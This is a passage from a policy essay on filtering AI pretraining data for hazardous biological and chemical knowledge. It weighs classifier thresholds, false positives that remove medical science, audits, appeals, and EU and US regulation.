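In the illustration, if M equals L, even the filter with 0.01% false positives does slightly more harm than good, because it loses 50,000 harmless documents to remove 45,000 dangerous ones. If M is a thousand times L, even the filter with 1% false positives is worth running, because it prevents 45 million L in harm and loses only 5 million L in harmless documents. A filter whose removals are 99% harmless could therefore be sensible for preventing catastrophe but not for removing insults.

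The rule requires p to be a real probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. Suppose half of a classifier's training examples were dangerous, and it gives a web page a score of 50%. If only one page in 10,000 on the web is dangerous, the true probability for that page is about 0.01%. Some language models also give scores so close to 0 or 1 that adjusting the threshold works badly. In the Iris test, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash caught 87.3% of harmful requests when the limit on flagging harmless ones was 10%, but only 46.6% when the limit was 5%.

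O'Brien and colleagues chose a threshold score of 0.0105, but did not derive it from how bad each kind of error is. It removed about 5% of the documents in the final stage of training, while a threshold of 0.5 would have removed about 2%. If the scores were true probabilities, 0.0105 would imply that missing a document with proxy knowledge is about 94 times as bad as losing a harmless one. The implied ratio was probably higher, because proxy knowledge was about three times as common in the classifier's training examples as in the web documents the word list flagged.

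### Facts that many documents repeat

The threshold rule treats each document separately, so it is only approximate when many documents contain the same fact. Suppose the filter catches 90% of the copies of a dangerous fact, and the model learns the fact if even one copy gets through, causing a loss of 1,000L. Removing a given copy then helps only if the filter also catches all the others.

| Copies of the fact | Chance of catching all the others | M for one copy | Threshold |
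|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1,000L | 0.1% |
| 10 | 39% | 387L | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.03L | 97% |

If there are 100 copies of a fact, a developer following the rule would keep nearly all of them, because removing any single copy achieves almost nothing. But removing all 100 might be well worthwhile. The developer therefore has to decide about the copies as a group, and either filter for that fact much more thoroughly or accept that the model will learn it. Removing only some of the copies may still help, since models often need several to learn a fact.

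The value of a harmless document also depends on what else is in the dataset. Losing one of a thousand pages on how vaccines work does very little harm, while losing the only paper on a rare disease may do a great deal.

### One threshold for hate speech and weapons knowledge

Suppose that keeping a hateful post does as much damage as losing a harmless one, while keeping a weapons document does a thousand times as much damage as losing a harmless document. The developer should then remove posts that are more than 50% likely to be hateful and documents that are more than 0.1% likely to contain weapons knowledge. A 5% chance would be enough to remove a paper for weapons knowledge but not a post for hate speech, so the two categories need different thresholds.

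A shared threshold can catch a smaller share of the more dangerous material. With one threshold for all categories, Iris caught 85% of the requests involving hate and harassment but only 61% of those about chemical weapons. Lowering the threshold for chemical weapons alone would catch more of those requests, but it would also flag more harmless texts about chemistry. Iris gives each text 14 separate scores, so the threshold can differ by harm, as Ovalle and colleagues suggest.

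### What over-removal costs biology and medicine

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an experiment that varied both error rates for models trained on simple stories in English and Spanish. In that experiment, false positives only reduced the total amount of training data. A weapons filter's false positives would fall mostly on a few sciences. In the illustration of half a billion documents, losing 5 million would remove only 1% of the dataset. But if 4 million of those came from the 10 million documents on biology and medicine, the model would lose 40% of its training data on those subjects.

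O'Brien and colleagues published 12 documents that their weak filter had removed, two chosen at random from each of six sources. They include a review of possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease, a study of patients with hepatitis B, an article on lung transplant rejection and an encyclopaedia entry on combining antibiotics. Others have almost nothing to do with biology, such as a news story on oil prices during the Covid-19 pandemic and an article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. None of the 12 would obviously help anyone make a weapon. The team acknowledges that its filters probably have high false-positive rates. It did not measure their accuracy on the actual training data because it would have been very difficult to label enough documents.

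The measured damage was nevertheless small. On MMLU, a test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the weakly filtered model 44.8% and the strongly filtered model 43.2%. Chance could explain these differences. However, the test could easily miss a loss of specialist knowledge about Crohn's disease that a doctor using the model would notice.

More aggressive safeguards can damage more of what a model knows. When Glarou and Jaggi trained a model to get worse at predicting medical documents, it also got worse at biology. Applying the method only to the medical words reduced this side effect but made the safeguard easier to undo. Glarou and Jaggi did not test how much harm wrongly flagged documents would add.

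A developer that notices a lost capability can restore much of it. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a model with 7 billion weights that researchers trained without documents on the programming language Rust. In a test of whether its code would compile, which a program must do before it can run, the model succeeded 17.6% of the time, compared with 44.7% for an unfiltered model. After both models trained on another 500 million tokens of unfiltered text, the figures were 37.4% and 41.1%. False positives therefore do less harm to a developer that keeps the removed text and can afford more training. The result also suggests that false negatives may do more harm than they appear to, since a capable model might learn a good deal about a dangerous subject from the few documents a filter missed.

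## Who sets and revises the categories, and how openly?

A filter's threshold depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. For training data, the developer normally makes that judgment, and outsiders seldom learn what it was. Social media companies were just as private until users, journalists and governments pressed them to publish their rules, hear appeals and accept outside review. Developers would find some of these practices more useful than the platforms' harm categories.

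### Published rules and their histories

When Facebook published its full rules in April 2018, outsiders could check its decisions against them but could not easily see when the rules changed. The following month, Summers (2018), in *Community Rules as Documents*, pointed out that the rules had no list of changes and that the page's design stopped the Internet Archive from saving usable copies. The software company GitHub, by contrast, kept its policies in its own system for tracking changes to code, where anyone could see who had changed a policy and when, ask a question or propose new wording. Only seven people had contributed, but the record was still useful. Meta has since added dated change logs to Facebook's rules.

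Version histories would be easy to apply to training data. A developer could number each version of its filter, record which version it used for each model, and publish the date of every change with a general reason. An attacker would learn nothing from the version number, but if a new model did worse at virology, researchers would know whether a change to the filter might be the cause.

### Appeals and the Oversight Board

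Appeals work on platforms because people notice when their posts disappear. Nobody tells an author that a developer has removed a paper from training data, and the author loses little because the paper is still online. The model's users lose more, but they can't tell whether a poor answer about tuberculosis is due to the filter or to some other weakness in the model.

Notifying authors would be impractical, since the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 35 million documents. A website where authors could look up their own papers would be more practical, but an attacker could check thousands of papers on it to learn which ones the developer considered dangerous. Taking complaints about subjects rather than individual papers would be safer. A medical society could report that a model lacks information about hepatitis, and the developer could then check which papers on hepatitis its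 filter had removed.

Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals from users who have exhausted the company's own process. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations do not. By the end of 2021, users had sent it more than a million appeals, and it had published 20 decisions, 14 of which overturned Meta's decision. The Board picks difficult cases, so this overturn rate doesn't show how often Meta is wrong. With so few decisions, the Board's influence comes mostly from its published reasons and recommendations, such as its advice in the Sudan case to clarify the exceptions for instructions about weapons.

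The Board also relies on Meta for information. When it reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts in 2021, it asked Facebook 46 questions, and the company declined to answer seven of them.

Mistakes in filtering are harder to undo than mistakes in moderation, so a board like the Oversight Board for training data would need to examine a trial run of the filter before pretraining began. It would also need virologists and chemists, whereas many of the Oversight Board's members are lawyers, journalists and human rights specialists.

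The board could publish only some of its cases. Documents that the filter wrongly removed are harmless, so the board could publish them with its reasons, much as O'Brien and colleagues published 12 of the documents their filter had removed. But it could not publish dangerous documents that the filter had missed. The public record would therefore consist almost entirely of wrongful removals, which might make the filter look much stricter than it was.

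### What a precise definition gives away

Attackers would learn where to look from a precise public list of hazardous topics. Publishing the classifier used to filter the data could be worse, because if the original dataset is also public, anyone can run the classifier on it and collect the removed documents, which are the ones an attacker would need to undo the filtering.

Secrecy also has dangers, because outsiders wouldn't know if a category was careless or included political material that a government wanted removed. They already have this problem with the BioTIER theme that SecureBio left unnamed.

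The conflict is less severe where governments have already published the categories. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, screened about 52,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review. They used a word filter and then a language model to score the papers on 17 categories aligned with US policy and the Australia Group's controls. They scored metadata, which is weak evidence of how much usable detail a paper contains. But their work shows that outsiders can examine a large collection without a company's help when the rules are public. A developer could publish the parts of its definition that repeat official lists and keep only its own experts' additions secret.

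### Panels, audits and published results

The dispute over the H5N1 papers is a precedent for restricted review. NSABB's members read the unpublished manuscripts, then published their votes and the arguments on each side without the sensitive details. One member complained that the security briefing was incomplete, and the quality of a panel's judgment depends on the information it receives.

Reviewers of a weapons filter would also need vetting. According to FedScoop, a US government report on AI and CBRN threats suggested training model evaluators on specific high-risk materials if they passed background checks or obtained security clearances. Such vetting protects sensitive details, but it also reduces the number of potential critics, and people who depend on a clearance may be reluctant to criticise the government that granted it.

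An audit could measure wrongful removals with fairly little work. If auditors read 1,000 randomly chosen documents that a filter removed and judged 890 harmless, they could be 95% confident that the true share of harmless documents among all those removed was within about two percentage points of 89%.

Dangerous documents that the filter kept are much harder to find. In the illustration of half a billion documents, the filter missed 5,000, or about one in 100,000 of those it kept. A random sample of 1,000 kept documents would have only about a 1% chance of including one. Auditors could instead add 200 dangerous documents of their own to a trial run and count how many the filter caught. If it caught 180, they could estimate its detection rate as 90%, plus or minus about four percentage points, but only for documents like the ones they had chosen.

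The developer could then keep its definitions private but publish the filter's detection rate, the share of removed documents that were harmless, and the amount removed from each scientific field. But these figures would measure only how well the filter applied its category. To judge whether the category was right, the auditors would need to read its definition and be free to object to it. They should also publish how often they disagreed, since reviewers of student biology projects disagreed so much.

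### What the EU code requires

Bengio and colleagues observed in February 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risks were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into law. For training data, the EU's code of practice comes closest to a requirement. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but the AI Act's obligations bind them either way. The European Commission's power to enforce those obligations was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

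The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which contains the code's safety rules, requires developers of the most capable models to adopt appropriate safeguards, taking into account how they will release the model. It lists filtering training data as one of eight examples. It illustrates filtering with data that might give a model bad tendencies, such as written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer, but not with weapons knowledge. A company could therefore comply without filtering out any dangerous knowledge. That would be harder to justify for an open-weight model, because the safeguards must also withstand attempts to train them away.

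A company that does filter must describe the filter and its limitations in a report to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on the market. It may redact this report only where national security law requires. Whenever it updates the report, it must attach a version number and a list of changes. It must also keep a detailed description of its safeguards for at least ten years. The public may receive only a summary, without details that would weaken the safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

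This is a sensible compromise between secrecy and accountability, if the AI Office has people who can judge a virology filter. The experts who led the drafting warned that the office needed many more specialists, and supported a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. The code also encourages developers to reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", but its reporting rules do not specifically require them to say how much harmless science a filter removed.

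### Guidance and proposals in the United States

American guidance is voluntary. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, released a second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in January 2025, and no final version seems to have followed. The draft suggests filtering out data that could make misuse more likely, and its examples are biological sequence data and known images of sexual abuse. Developers can find known images by matching copies, and nobody needs a model to learn from them, but a great deal of medical research relies on biological sequences.

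A more careful appendix on chemical and biological misuse suggests excluding certain content, such as data on viruses and toxins. But it warns that models may infer the missing knowledge from other biology, that someone who steals a model could train it on the excluded data, and that the filter may hinder legitimate researchers. The appendix also sorts capabilities by how their benefits compare with their dangers.

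| Profile | Examples | Suggested access |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed dual-use | combining scientific knowledge from many sources | identity checks and monitoring |
| High-impact dual-use | laboratory assistance; acquiring or designing agents | proof of institutional affiliation, with closer monitoring |
| Predominantly harmful | turning agents into weapons; evading biosecurity checks | highly restricted |

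NIST uses these profiles to suggest who should have access to a capability. A developer could adapt them for training data by filtering most strictly for the last group. Filtering even that group would require expert judgement, because it includes growing an agent in large quantities, which some vaccine manufacturers also do.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, lists data filtering among the possible safeguards against biological misuse. It says that only some of its members' safety frameworks mention filtering, and warns that combinations of apparently harmless data can produce dangerous capabilities. The list is not meant to be prescriptive, so it does not commit members to filtering any data.

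Congress has not passed a law giving the government broad authority over AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). The research policy of July 2026 does not apply to most purely computational work. A policy of 5 November on screening orders for synthetic DNA places duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on AI developers. One Senate bill would have NIST set standards for making certain biological datasets ready for AI use, which could add to what models learn about biology.

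*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill, is more relevant to catastrophic risk. Its July text covers risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. According to the legislation tracker PRIA, it would require certain developers to publish a safety framework and undergo annual outside audits. The government would license independent verifiers under conflict-of-interest rules. These verifiers could examine a training-data filter, but perhaps only if the developer's framework relied on one. The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It had not become law by early December and will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in January 2027.

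A federal law could also reduce openness. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden a California law that makes AI companies disclose summaries of their training data. Such summaries could help outsiders notice that a whole kind of source was missing, though they would not reveal a filter's definitions.

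### Open models, biosecurity and over-restriction

Developers of open-weight models have the most to gain from filtering, because they can't monitor users or withdraw a model after release. Some have cited filtering as a reason why releasing the weights is acceptable, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute found that the effects of filtering do not necessarily survive further training. Developers who use filtering to justify a release have a motive to overstate what it achieves, which is a good reason for somebody else to test it.

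Open developers also help write the guidance. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, commented on the first draft of NIST's guidance on misuse and reports that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. Public drafts let anyone object to a category before it takes effect, though organisations with paid staff are much more likely to object than the patients or scientists a category might affect.

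Many biosecurity specialists want controls on the data itself. Crook and Pannu (2026) report that more than 100 researchers endorsed such controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where scientists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* recommends testing models for pandemic-level risks first, because nobody can test for every harmful capability. Applied to training data, that advice would favour a narrow pathogen category over a broad one.

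Critics of over-restriction could accept a narrow category too, since the Fink committee objected to vague ones. The two sides are therefore closer on the worst material than their general positions suggest. Their remaining disagreement is partly about values, and an audit can't settle that part.

### Who bears the cost

Developers are only partly affected by their own mistakes. If a filter removes too much biology, some customers may switch to another model, but users who never learn what is missing will get worse answers. The people harmed most are those who need uncommon knowledge, such as a doctor treating a rare infection or a scientist in a country where that infection is common.

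Institutions with money and expertise can more easily restore the knowledge that filtering removes. The attacks that cheaply restored viral knowledge to protein models would work equally well for a legitimate laboratory with the right data. A clinic that uses a commercial chatbot can't retrain it, and may not qualify for a restricted-access version if the company accepts only well-known institutions. A developer that keeps such a version should therefore budget for vetting small and foreign institutions, instead of leaving them with the filtered model.

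If a filter removes too little, the victims of an attack suffer most of the harm, and most of them will never have used the model. They can't appeal beforehand, and afterwards it may be impossible to prove that a particular document contributed. Competition adds pressure to remove too little, because customers notice missing biology sooner than a slightly lower risk of a pandemic. These problems are the best argument for giving someone outside the company a say in the threshold. The outsider would need to hear from both potential victims and the model's users, because a regulator that would take the blame for an attack but not for a missed diagnosis would have a motive to remove too much.
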